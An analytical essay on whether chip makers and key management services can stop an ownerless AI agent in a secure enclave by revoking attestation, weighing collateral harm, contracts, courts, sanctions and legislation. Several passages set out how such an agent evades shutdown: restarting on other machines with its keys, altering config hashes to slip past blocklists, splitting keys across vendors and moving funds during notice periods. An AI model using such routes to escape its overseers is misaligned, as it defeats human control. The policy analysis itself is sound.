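Many agents share such quotes with anyone. TEE_HEE published one, dstack can send one to everyone who connects, and the Flashtestations registry saves complete quotes on a blockchain, where nobody can delete them. Any reader could forward one to Intel, which already invites reports of attestation keys being used maliciously.

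But an old quote may identify the wrong machine. If the agent has moved since signing it, revocation would miss the agent and affect whoever now rents the old server. A careful investigator would ask the agent for a new quote containing a random number. If the agent shows its quotes only to its key management service (KMS), the KMS operator may be the only outsider who can identify the machine.

Intel itself is poorly placed to find the machine running a particular agent. In its older attestation service, every quote passed through Intel and contained the program's measurements, so Intel could in principle have refused to vouch for one program. But the signature scheme hid which processor had signed. Today each quote identifies its machine, but Intel doesn't normally see the quote. Intel's terms of use forbid production systems from requesting collateral for each check, so they have to keep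 a cache. Intel sees the cache refresh its copies, but can't tell from this whose quotes they are used to check.

Customers of Intel's Trust Authority are an exception because they send their quotes to that service. NVIDIA learns more than Intel does because each fresh OCSP query is about a particular certificate. NVIDIA can therefore see that somebody is checking a certain GPU, but not what the GPU is running.

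The owner of a server with Xeon Scalable processors has to register it with Intel before it can attest, and Intel keeps at least some metadata about it. Intel can use that record to confirm that a PPID belongs to a genuine machine, but the record wouldn't show who is currently renting the machine.

A cloud company can often be more selective than a chip maker. Google hashes each TDX virtual machine's project number, zone and instance number and puts the result in the quote. An outsider sees only the hash, but Google could presumably compute the hash for every virtual machine it runs to find the match. It could then shut down that virtual machine and leave others on the same server running, which Intel cannot do.

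### What a factory reset changes

The owner of a revoked server may be able to restore it by choosing "SGX Factory Reset" in the BIOS menu. The processors then establish new shared keys, and the server gets a new PIID. The owner has to register the server again, and Intel then issues new PCK certificates. The old certificates stay on the revocation list, but the server no longer uses them.

Intel can refuse to register a server that contains a revoked processor, even after a reset, because a reset doesn't replace the processor. Intel probably recognises the processor by its Processor Registration ID, a separate identifier that the server includes in its registration data. The owner may therefore be able to restore the server with a reset if Intel revokes only the certificates, but has to buy another processor if Intel revokes the processor too.

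Resetting a server requires a reboot, and the new keys would probably make everything sealed under the old ones unreadable. An agent whose only wallet key was sealed on that server would then lose it permanently, even if the host reset the server only to help its other customers.

| Identifier | What it identifies | Changes with a security update? | Changes with a factory reset? |
|---|---|---|---|
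| FMSPC | A type of processor | No | No |
| PPID | A processor or a registered machine | No | Probably, on multi-socket platforms |
| PIID | A machine since its last reset | No | Yes |
| PCK certificate | A machine in one TCB state | Yes, if the update changes that state | Yes |
| Code measurement | A program and its configuration | No, unless the program changes too | No |

Only the code measurement in the last row identifies the agent, and no chip maker keeps a list of those.

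### Who else gets hit

Cloud companies put many customers on one server, and all the TDX virtual machines on it depend on the same PCK, so revoking the server's certificates affects all of them. Revoking an AMD chip's certificate also affects everyone whose attestation reports the chip signs. Google's *Confidential VM attestation* describes the AMD Secure Processor, which signs those reports, as a shared resource on the physical server.

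NVIDIA may be able to target agents more narrowly, because a GPU in confidential mode usually serves one virtual machine at a time. Revoking the GPU's certificate might therefore affect only the agent using it. But the owner can't repair the GPU and will have trouble renting it to anyone else who needs attestation.

All the numbers in this example are assumptions, chosen to show the scale. An agent shares a server with 29 other confidential virtual machines, 10 of which depend on somebody who checks revocation and TCB status. Every other server also runs 30 confidential virtual machines, and about a third of them depend on such checks. There are 15,000 servers with the same processor type and missing update as the agent's server, 40,000 with that processor type in any state, and 300,000 with certificates from Intel's Platform CA.

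| What Intel does | Servers affected | Other virtual machines on them | Those that depend on a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revokes one server's certificates | 1 | 29 | 10 |
| Marks the unpatched version out of date | 15,000 | About 450,000 | About 150,000 |
| Lets the processor type's collateral expire | 40,000 | About 1.2 million | About 400,000 |
| Revokes the Platform CA | 300,000 | About 9 million | About 3 million |

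Even the narrowest measure harms ten other customers, the ones who check attestation strictly. A medical service that gets its keys from a strict KMS might fail to restart, while the agent might be unaffected if it only posts on social media and spends from its own wallet. The agent's host can also undo the second measure by installing the update.

The number of other virtual machines sharing the agent's server varies a lot. Google's tutorial uses a virtual machine with four virtual processors, and a large server could probably fit dozens of that size. If the agent has a server to itself, revoking the certificates affects no one else.

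The host could also reduce the damage by moving its other customers to different servers before Intel published the new list. But a host willing to do that could just switch off the agent. Intel's help matters most when the host refuses to act, and in that case no one will move the other customers.

Cutting off a customer is no more precise than cutting off a machine, because one KMS operator's account with NVIDIA or Trust Authority may serve hundreds of agents.

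### When the agent can start elsewhere

An agent that can restart on another machine with its keys, like Agent B in the earlier example, survives the loss of one machine. It also keeps the wallet address and accounts that other people recognise it by.

Intel would then need a quote from the new machine before it could revoke again, and a second group of neighbours would lose valid attestation. With the numbers assumed above, revoking five servers in turn would harm about 50 customers who depend on checks, and the agent might still be running on a sixth. Intel could avoid revoking servers one by one by revoking something broader, such as the Platform CA, but the harm to everybody else rises much faster than the chance of stopping the agent.

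### Lists that identify the agent

A list of code measurements still applies when the program moves to another machine. A KMS can already enforce such a list, since it checks the measurements as well as the hardware signature before it releases any keys.

According to Phala, one register of the TDX quote in dstack covers an instance ID, a hash of the application's configuration, and the application's link to its KMS. A KMS could refuse a program on every server by banning its configuration hash, and could probably refuse a single copy by its instance ID. Neither would affect the server's other tenants.

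Banning an agent's hash also stops every other agent with the same hash. TEE_HEE's configuration file contained its own API keys, so its hash was almost certainly unique. But if a developer started 200 agents from one configuration and gave each its secrets later, banning their shared hash would stop all 200, even if only one had misbehaved.

Blocklists are also easy to evade, because changing one byte of the configuration produces a different hash. An approved list works better because it excludes everything not on it, including slightly altered copies of a banned program. The contracts behind dstack applications and NEAR's Shade Agents already use approved lists, and removing an entry has much the same effect as a ban.

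Some operators haven't set a list of allowed configurations, so they can't use one to remove an agent. *Is private inference real yet?*, a review of services that run AI models in enclaves, examined NEAR's gateway to such models in spring 2026. The gateway checked each server's attestation, but its operator hadn't set the list, so any TDX virtual machine with a current TCB could pass. One client program made up for this by accepting only exact hashes of the application and the operating system image.

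A measurement list binds only the parties that use it, so if a network bans an agent's code, the agent can still deal with everybody outside that network. But a KMS can stop the agent entirely if it holds the only copy of the agent's long-lived keys. Once the KMS bans the agent's code, the agent can't get those keys again on any machine, and it stops at its next restart without harm to anyone else. Intel can't sign anything that is as precise or as hard for the agent to escape. This works only if somebody still controls the list, and makers who lock themselves out often give up that control.

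### A second party that can withdraw approval

If relying parties also require a statement from the server's operator, the operator can withdraw its approval too. Intel's version of this statement is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), though Intel doesn't sign it. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a draft standard by Intel employees Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), defines its format.

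1. The operator reads the server's PIID from its registration data, its PCK certificate or a quote.

2. The operator, or another company acting for it, signs a statement that links the PIID to the owner's name and gives a start and end date.

3. When a verifier receives a quote from that server, it compares the PIID in the quote with the one in the statement. If they match, it reports the owner's name.

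4. The relying party decides whether it trusts that owner and whoever signed the statement.

The draft provides no way to revoke a single endorsement before it expires, and Intel's tool gives each one a lifetime of five years by default. An operator can issue endorsements with shorter lifetimes. It can also sign each batch or each tenant's servers under a separate intermediate certificate, then revoke that certificate if needed. If it signs for its whole fleet under one certificate, it has the same problem as Intel with the Platform CA.

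The long lifetime matters if someone removes a server from its data centre. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) describes a dishonest operator who does this with an endorsed machine. The machine can keep producing acceptable evidence from anywhere until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its inventory.

An operator that still controls the server an agent runs on can stop the agent more directly by shutting down the virtual machine than by withdrawing the endorsement. The endorsement may matter more as a way for outsiders to learn whom to contact about an agent, since a POE includes the name of the company that can switch the agent off, which they can't get from a PPID alone.

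Few relying parties can demand a POE yet. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Benny_Intel told developers on Intel's forum that the first release of Intel's generator only extracted identifiers. The draft of July 2026 describes a generator that also signs endorsements and a second tool that checks them, but operators still have to distribute the endorsements separately from the quotes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Intel plans to put them inside the quote in a later version, which gives operators a reason to wait. When that paper came out, the hosting companies OVH and OpenMetal offered no endorsement of their own, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD.

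Google publishes a registry of the TDX hosts in its cloud, and anyone can look up the PPID from a quote to see whether the server belongs to Google. Flashbots has built this check into its verification library. Flashbots would prefer POE, which any host could adopt, but chose Google's registry because it is available now. If Google deleted a server's entry, verifiers that require one would presumably reject every virtual machine on that server, so deleting the entry would be no more precise than revoking the server's PCK certificates.

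Proof of Cloud, the alliance whose members inspect one another's servers, serves hosts that can't or won't sign for themselves. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* lists 11 members, including iExec, Phala, Secret Network, Flashbots and Automata. At the first inspection ceremony, members attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb, with a sixth to follow. They used random challenges, verified the quotes live and compared hashes of the results, according to zkVerify (2025), which took part.

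The alliance plans a second level based on a method proposed in *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025). Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records which software the server has loaded. The method compares the TPM's records with the virtual machine's own measurements, which ties the quote to one data centre's equipment. It can also expose a tampered hypervisor, whereas POE doesn't cover the hypervisor. A third level would monitor servers continuously.

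Phala advertises that anyone can use Proof of Cloud to "detect and revoke compromised or relocated hardware immediately", but the alliance had not yet built a way to do this immediately. Software couldn't query its register, so if members stopped vouching for a server, a KMS or smart contract could respond only after a person updated its rules.

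## Who could make a vendor use this power, and what follows from its holding it?

There seems to be no public case of a court or government making Intel, NVIDIA or AMD revoke an attestation certificate because of what a program did. But the chip makers' contracts already let them cut off many customers without an order, and issuers of web certificates have withdrawn some banks' certificates because of sanctions. If chip makers began revoking certificates over conduct, courts and governments would have a way to act against an agent that has no operator. Attestation might also become less useful to everyone else, because a certificate could then be revoked even when the hardware was safe.

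### What the service contracts allow

The June 2025 agreement for Intel's Trust Authority service lets Intel end a customer's access "for any reason, or no reason at all" (Intel, 2025). Intel must give written notice first, but the agreement sets no minimum period. Intel may also suspend access to comply with local law. In most disputes neither side can recover more than $25,000, and a customer can't claim lost revenue even if it loses the service permanently. If a government order forces Intel to stop, the agreement may excuse it from liability altogether.

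The agreement also bars customers from using Trust Authority to impersonate people, break the law or enable spam. A key management service (KMS) that used it to admit a fraudulent agent might be in breach, but Intel wouldn't have to prove this, since it needs no reason to end the agreement.

NVIDIA promises its paying customers more protection against termination. Its confidential computing terms, revised in September 2026, require a paid licence for commercial use of its attestation services. Under the main licence agreement, NVIDIA may end the contract early if the customer's use violates the terms, the law or someone else's rights, or if NVIDIA reasonably judges that the law requires termination. NVIDIA must give notice, and a customer usually has 30 days to correct a breach.

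Developers who used the free research version in 2025 had almost no protection, because the agreement let NVIDIA suspend a free cloud service at any time for any reason. The agreement also bans using the free version to run an exchange or coin service. An agent that trades tokens might have broken that rule, but NVIDIA didn't allow the free version in production at all.

| Agreement | When the company may end access | Limit on most claims |
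|---|---|---|
| Intel, Trust Authority | For any reason or none, with written notice | $25,000 |
| NVIDIA, paid licence | For a breach or to comply with the law, with notice | What NVIDIA received for the product in the previous 12 months |
| NVIDIA, free research version | For any reason, at any time | $100 |

These agreements bind whoever runs the verifier. They don't bind an agent that shows its quote to a Trust Authority customer, or a verifier that downloads Intel's public revocation list and checks quotes itself. If Intel closed a KMS's account, the KMS could start checking quotes itself, and the certificates of the machines its agents run on would still be valid.

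Neither company promises in these agreements to keep a particular machine's certificate valid. If Intel revoked a server's certificate, the host would have to seek a remedy elsewhere, perhaps under its contract with the server's manufacturer. The agent could not sue, because the law doesn't treat a program as a person.

NVIDIA's 2026 terms make a revocation harder to hide. A customer that stores NVIDIA's attestation results for its own users must tell them promptly about any revocation, publish how often it refreshes the results, and let users check with NVIDIA directly.

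### Could a court order a revocation?

Suppose an AI agent running in a secure enclave defrauds a bank. Its makers have given up their own access to it, and its host is abroad and ignores letters. The bank asks a US court to order Intel to revoke the host's certificates.

The court would first need a defendant. US judges have dealt with unknown defendants before, most clearly in cases about botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. In 2010 Microsoft sued 27 unnamed "John Does" over a botnet called Waledac, and a federal court in Virginia ordered Verisign to disable 277 domain names. Verisign had done nothing wrong, but it runs the .com registry and so controlled the domain names the botnet needed.

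Intel could object that an injunction normally binds only the defendant and people acting with the defendant. In a criminal investigation, prosecutors could try the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders to support their other decisions. In 1977 the Supreme Court relied on it to make New York Telephone help the FBI record the numbers suspects dialled. In 2016 a judge in California used it to order Apple to write software that would weaken the passcode protection on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, a judge in New York rejected a similar request, and the government dropped the California case after finding another way into the phone.

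Adding a certificate to a revocation list looks more like the telephone case, since Intel already publishes revocations and wouldn't have to build anything. But a judge would also have to consider the harm to other tenants on the server and whether the order would stop the agent. If the agent could get its keys from a KMS and restart elsewhere the next day, the judge might reasonably prefer an order against the KMS operator.

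### Sanctions and informal pressure

Intel, NVIDIA and AMD all have their headquarters in Santa Clara, California, so all three are subject to US law. US sanctions forbid American companies to deal with sanctioned people or groups, or with their property. If a sanctioned group owned an enclave agent, Intel's lawyers might advise it to revoke the certificate of the agent's machine to be safe. It isn't clear that the law would require this, because Intel may not be providing the agent a service merely by not revoking the certificate.

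An agent without an owner raises a harder question, similar to one raised by Tornado Cash. The US Treasury sanctioned the service's smart contracts in 2022. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the contracts nobody could change were not property, because nobody could own or control them, so the Treasury could not block them under the law it had used. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. An enclave agent differs in that it may rent a server and hold money, which a court might treat as property even if it ruled that the program was not.

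The government may not need a formal order. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel. The stake came without a board seat, and there is no sign that officials have used it to influence attestation. But a company with the government as a large shareholder might find an informal request hard to refuse, and outsiders might never learn of it.

### Certificates withdrawn for other reasons

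The nearest precedent is the revocation of web certificates. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western issuers revoked certificates belonging to several sanctioned Russian banks, including VTB. They did so because of who owned the websites, not because anyone had stolen the banks' keys.

The banks' servers kept running, much as an agent on a revoked machine does, but browsers that detected the revocation warned customers away. In March 2022 Russia set up a state certificate authority. Yandex's browser accepted its certificates, while Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not. Customers could install the state's root certificate, but that would also have let the state impersonate other websites to them. The revocations therefore pushed some users towards a system with weaker protection.

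A website can apply to another issuer because browsers accept certificates from dozens of them. An agent on an Intel server can use only Intel as its issuer, so it would have to move to a different make of processor to change issuers.

Courts can also stop a revocation. In July 2024 the certificate issuer DigiCert discovered that it had left out an underscore when checking who controlled certain domains. Industry rules gave it 24 hours to revoke more than 83,000 certificates. Alegeus, which handles payments for health accounts, quickly obtained a temporary order from a federal court in Utah barring DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. DigiCert then gave customers who needed more time until 3 August, a few days after the original deadline.

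An innocent company that shared a server with a fraudulent agent might try the same against Intel. It would be in a weaker position than Alegeus, which was DigiCert's customer and knew the deadline. A cloud tenant usually has no contract with Intel and might learn of a revocation only after it took effect.

A dispute between Apple and Facebook is a better comparison for a revocation over conduct. In January 2019 Apple revoked the certificate behind the iPhone apps that Facebook had made for its staff, because Facebook had used that certificate to distribute a research app to the public. Employees couldn't open any of the staff apps, including harmless ones such as an app for staff transport. Apple restored Facebook's access a day later. The revocation took effect quickly because iPhones check an app's certificate before opening it, whereas an Intel server will start a TDX virtual machine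 without checking any revocation list.

### A switch inside the chip

NVIDIA has publicly opposed building a similar control into its GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators summoned the company's executives in the summer of 2025 over suspected "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, answered in August with a post in English and Chinese.

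In NVIDIA's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argues that a hardware kill switch would create a single point of failure that attackers could exploit. His main example is the Clipper Chip of 1993, a US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. He likens a GPU that has a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He accepts optional software that the owner controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature.

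The company can still revoke a GPU's attestation certificate, and this doesn't contradict the post. A switch inside the chip would stop the GPU from computing for every user, whether or not anybody asked for attestation. After a revocation, the GPU computes as before, and only people who check its certificate have a reason to reject it, so the owner of a GPU that never attests might not notice.

Reber's objection to single points of failure applies to part of the attestation system, since an attacker who took over NVIDIA's certificate-status service could make uncompromised GPUs fail checks worldwide. But the attacker couldn't disable a hospital's scanner unless the scanner depended on attestation.

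NVIDIA also warrants in its main licence that, to its knowledge, its paid software contains no "disabling code" when the customer receives it. The warranty does not cover the certificates.

Some politicians did want chips to have a built-in off switch. In 2025 Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips after their sale and to stop a chip from starting up if its owner had no export licence for it. The startup block would have given the licensing authority much the same power over GPUs that Intel had over early SGX enclaves, which could not start without Intel's approval.

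### Location checks in Congress

The Chip Security Act, the bill that has come closest to passing, mainly covers the first part. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025 to detect smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The August 2025 version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) required that, before export, every covered chip have a mechanism for checking its location.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser text on 26 March 2026. Under its definition, a security mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic on-site audits (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department would have a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move illegal chips in or out beforehand.

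According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a draft of the bill avoided mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip's functions without due process. If that prohibition stays in the bill, lawyers may have to decide whether revoking a certificate disables a function. The GPU would still compute, but its confidential mode would be of little use to customers who need proof that the mode is on.

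The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, who cosponsors the act, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA announced on 30 November that specialist AI cloud companies outside the US must use its Fleet Intelligence software.

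The act was not yet law in early December 2026. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

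A location check wouldn't stop an agent, but it could help people find one. NVIDIA or a regulator might be able to match the certificate in an agent's GPU report to a particular data centre, and then contact the host. Location checks and attestation may also share a key, because a location signal is little use unless the chip signs it, and the obvious key to sign with is the one that already identifies the GPU in attestation. The government might then ask NVIDIA to revoke the certificate of any GPU found in the wrong country. An agent on a smuggled GPU would then lose its attestation even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

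### The case for letting vendors act

A court can't do much to an enclave agent if nobody can give it orders. But a chip maker has an office, lawyers and assets, so a court can summon it, hear its objections and punish it for ignoring an order. If the company makes a mistake, the people harmed know who is responsible.

Supporters can add that Intel already has this power and needs it to deal with stolen keys. Removing it would make enclaves less secure, so the practical choice is when Intel may use it. It may be safer to settle that in law before an emergency than to let a few executives decide during one.

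The best objection is that revocation would stop the wrong agents. Somebody who wants to release an agent that nobody can stop will avoid designs that need attestation to restart. Careful developers, who use a strict KMS and show their customers current quotes, would be the most exposed. This is a good argument against using revocation as a routine penalty. It is weaker against using it as a last resort, because a malicious agent may still need attestation for something, such as access to a valuable service, and its makers may have made mistakes.

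Critics could also say that revoking attestation will rarely be the only option left. Police can look for the people who released the agent, a host can switch off its server, and the issuer of a token like USDC can freeze the agent's address. A law could require officials to show that they had tried these options before they asked a chip maker to act.

### If a company silences lawful users

A vendor that can revoke a fraudulent agent can also revoke one that publishes leaked documents or raises money for an unpopular cause. Such an agent may be legal in one country and illegal in another. The vendor would have to choose which government to obey, and its contracts give the people affected little protection if it chooses badly.

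Competition between chip makers gives agents some protection, since an agent cut off by Intel may be able to move to an AMD server. But this protects only agents whose keys can move, and a government that could order one company to cut off an agent could probably order the other to do the same.

Public logs would make abuse easier to detect. Intel's revocation lists are already public, but an entry shows little more than a certificate's serial number, the date and sometimes a short reason. A fuller log could also record who asked for the revocation, under which law, and how to appeal. Because Intel signs its lists, anyone could keep copies and expose the company if it gave different lists to different people.

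Some pressure would not show up in such a log. Intel could quietly refuse to issue a machine's next certificate. NVIDIA's status service reports on one certificate at a time, so an outsider learns of a revocation only by checking the right GPU. A court could also forbid the company to explain an entry.

A waiting period would let people object before they lost anything. Intel could revoke stolen keys immediately but give two weeks' notice before a revocation over conduct. The agent could use those two weeks to move its keys and money, so giving honest users longer to appeal would make revocation less effective against an agent that can move.

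### From "secure" to "approved"

At present, Intel revokes a machine's certificate for security reasons, usually because somebody may have stolen the machine's key. If Intel also revoked certificates over tenants' conduct, a verifier couldn't tell whether a machine was insecure or somebody had objected to what its tenant was doing. Verifiers would also start to see a valid certificate as permission to operate.

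Web certificate issuers have argued for years about whether they should police the sites they certify. In 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, said that issuers were badly placed to police phishing and malware because they see little of a website's content and can't remove a single bad page, only withdraw the certificate for the whole domain. Intel sees even less of an agent than an issuer sees of a website, and a machine's certificate covers all the tenants on it.

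A chip maker could separate revocation for stolen keys from revocation for conduct. The standard for revocation lists already allows different reason codes, including one for a stolen key and one called "privilege withdrawn". Intel could go further and publish a separate list for conduct. A bank might enforce both lists, while the operator of a key management service (KMS) who cared only about stolen keys could ignore the conduct list.

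Separate lists for security and conduct revocations would require new verifier software, because Intel's library doesn't let a program accept one kind of revocation and reject the other. They would also make conduct revocations weaker, because anyone sympathetic to an agent could decline to enforce them. A government that wanted the agent stopped might then press Intel to put it on the security list.

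### Why verifiers might stop checking

Checking revocation costs a KMS something whenever it locks out an honest agent. Let *s* be the number of thieves that checking keeps out each year and *L* the average loss from one thief. Let *w* be the number of honest agents it locks out and *B* the cost of each lockout. Checking pays for itself when

*s* × *L* > *w* × *B*

Suppose a KMS has the invented figures *s* = 2, *L* = $50,000, *w* = 5 and *B* = $4,000. Checking saves it $100,000 a year and costs $20,000. Then Intel revokes a few servers because of misbehaving agents, and 20 honest neighbours that use this KMS fail the check too. This raises *w* to 25 and the cost to $100,000, so the KMS gains nothing from checking. If it turns the check off, people with stolen keys get in as well.

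The calculation leaves out any benefit to the KMS from excluding misbehaving agents. That benefit may be small for a KMS that only hands out keys, but an exchange that expects to lose money to fraudulent agents might welcome Intel's help and check more often. Putting conduct revocations on a separate list would also solve most of the problem, since the KMS could ignore that list and keep *w* at 5.

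Governments could make checking attestation compulsory, but that would finish turning it from a security check into a licence. Many agents also deal with people and smart contracts on which no single government can impose this requirement.

### An order to certify something false

Intel revokes a machine by signing a list, and it could help somebody impersonate an agent by signing a certificate for a machine that isn't a real enclave. It has to keep the keys for both, so a promise never to revoke a machine over an agent's conduct wouldn't remove the danger of impersonation. Courts that got used to ordering Intel to sign revocations might also order it to sign false certificates.

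In 2013 a US court made Lavabit, an encrypted email service, give the FBI the private key for its website, and the owner closed the service. When the order became public, the issuer of Lavabit's certificate revoked it because somebody else had the key. If a government obtained Intel's signing key in this way, no issuer above Intel could revoke it.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that US officials could use a national security letter to make a chip maker disclose the signing keys of particular machines, though it calls this speculative. These letters demand records and usually bar the recipient from telling anyone. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The paper probably overstates what they can do, because the law limits them to certain kinds of customer record, so officials would likely need a different order.

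The paper also argues that, to read what passes through an enclave, a spy would need both the vendor's keys and the cooperation of the company that runs the server. A government with both companies in its territory might get both the keys and the cooperation. It could then put a fake enclave between the agent and its KMS and collect the agent's keys.

Commercial interest offers some protection. The paper quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that the technology makes forced disclosure too expensive, since one whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions. That risk may deter a company from helping willingly, but we can't infer from it what the company would do under a secret order.

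Public logs help less here than they do with websites. Browser makers now expect issuers to record new certificates in these logs, a practice that spread after hackers obtained false certificates from the Dutch issuer DigiNotar in 2011. A domain's owner can search the logs for certificates it never requested. If Intel certified a machine that didn't exist, there would be no owner to notice the false certificate, and its log entry would look like one for any new server. A verifier that also required a signature from the server's operator would be harder to fool, because the government would need the operator's help too.

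### Splitting the power

An agent can reduce its dependence on any one vendor by splitting its signing key among *n* machines, each certified by a different company. Each machine holds one share of the key, and any *t* of them can sign together. A key management service (KMS) gives a machine its share only after checking its attestation.

To impersonate the agent, *t* companies would have to certify fake machines. To stop it from signing, *n* − *t* + 1 companies would have to make their machines lose their shares. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so for a given number of machines, raising *t* makes the agent harder to impersonate but easier to stop. With one machine each from Intel, AMD and Amazon's Nitro system, the choices are as follows.

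| Shares needed to sign | Companies needed to impersonate the agent | Companies needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

The middle row looks like a sensible compromise, since no company can do either alone. But all three companies are American, so one government could perhaps order two of them to act. Adding hosts in other countries doesn't change who makes the chips. Signing is also slower, because the machines must exchange messages for each signature.

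The power to revoke could be divided in a similar way. Verifiers might require signatures from the chip maker, a court and an independent body before accepting a conduct list. No single company could then silence an agent, and Intel could still revoke stolen keys quickly on the ordinary list. No such independent body exists, and somebody would have to decide which country's courts could sign.

People who want a last resort may not like the first kind of sharing, because an agent spread over several vendors is harder for any one vendor to stop. They have more reason to like the second, which keeps the power but makes it slower to use.

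### Hardware without a vendor

Open hardware might remove the company at the top of the chain. *Physical integrity* describes the Trustless TEE Initiative, which aims to develop enclaves that people can use without trusting Intel, AMD or a cloud company. One project is a signing chip that doesn't store its key but regenerates it from tiny differences in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy. Another uses a method called IRIS to inspect a finished chip without damaging it, so buyers can compare it with the published design. The signing chip is a four-year programme, and the full enclave still needs a feasibility study.

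Even then, a stranger on the internet would have to know that a key belonged to one of these chips rather than to software imitating one. Somebody would have to inspect each chip and publish its public key. A group of inspectors in different countries could share that job, so that no single company could withdraw approval for every chip. But the group would still keep a list of approved keys, and governments and victims of fraud would soon ask it to remove some of them.

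Other projects replace one vendor with another. Darkbloom, from the company Eigen Labs, runs AI models on ordinary Apple computers and relies on Apple's attestation. An agent that moved there would escape Intel's revocation lists, but it would depend on Apple, which has already revoked a Facebook certificate over the company's conduct.
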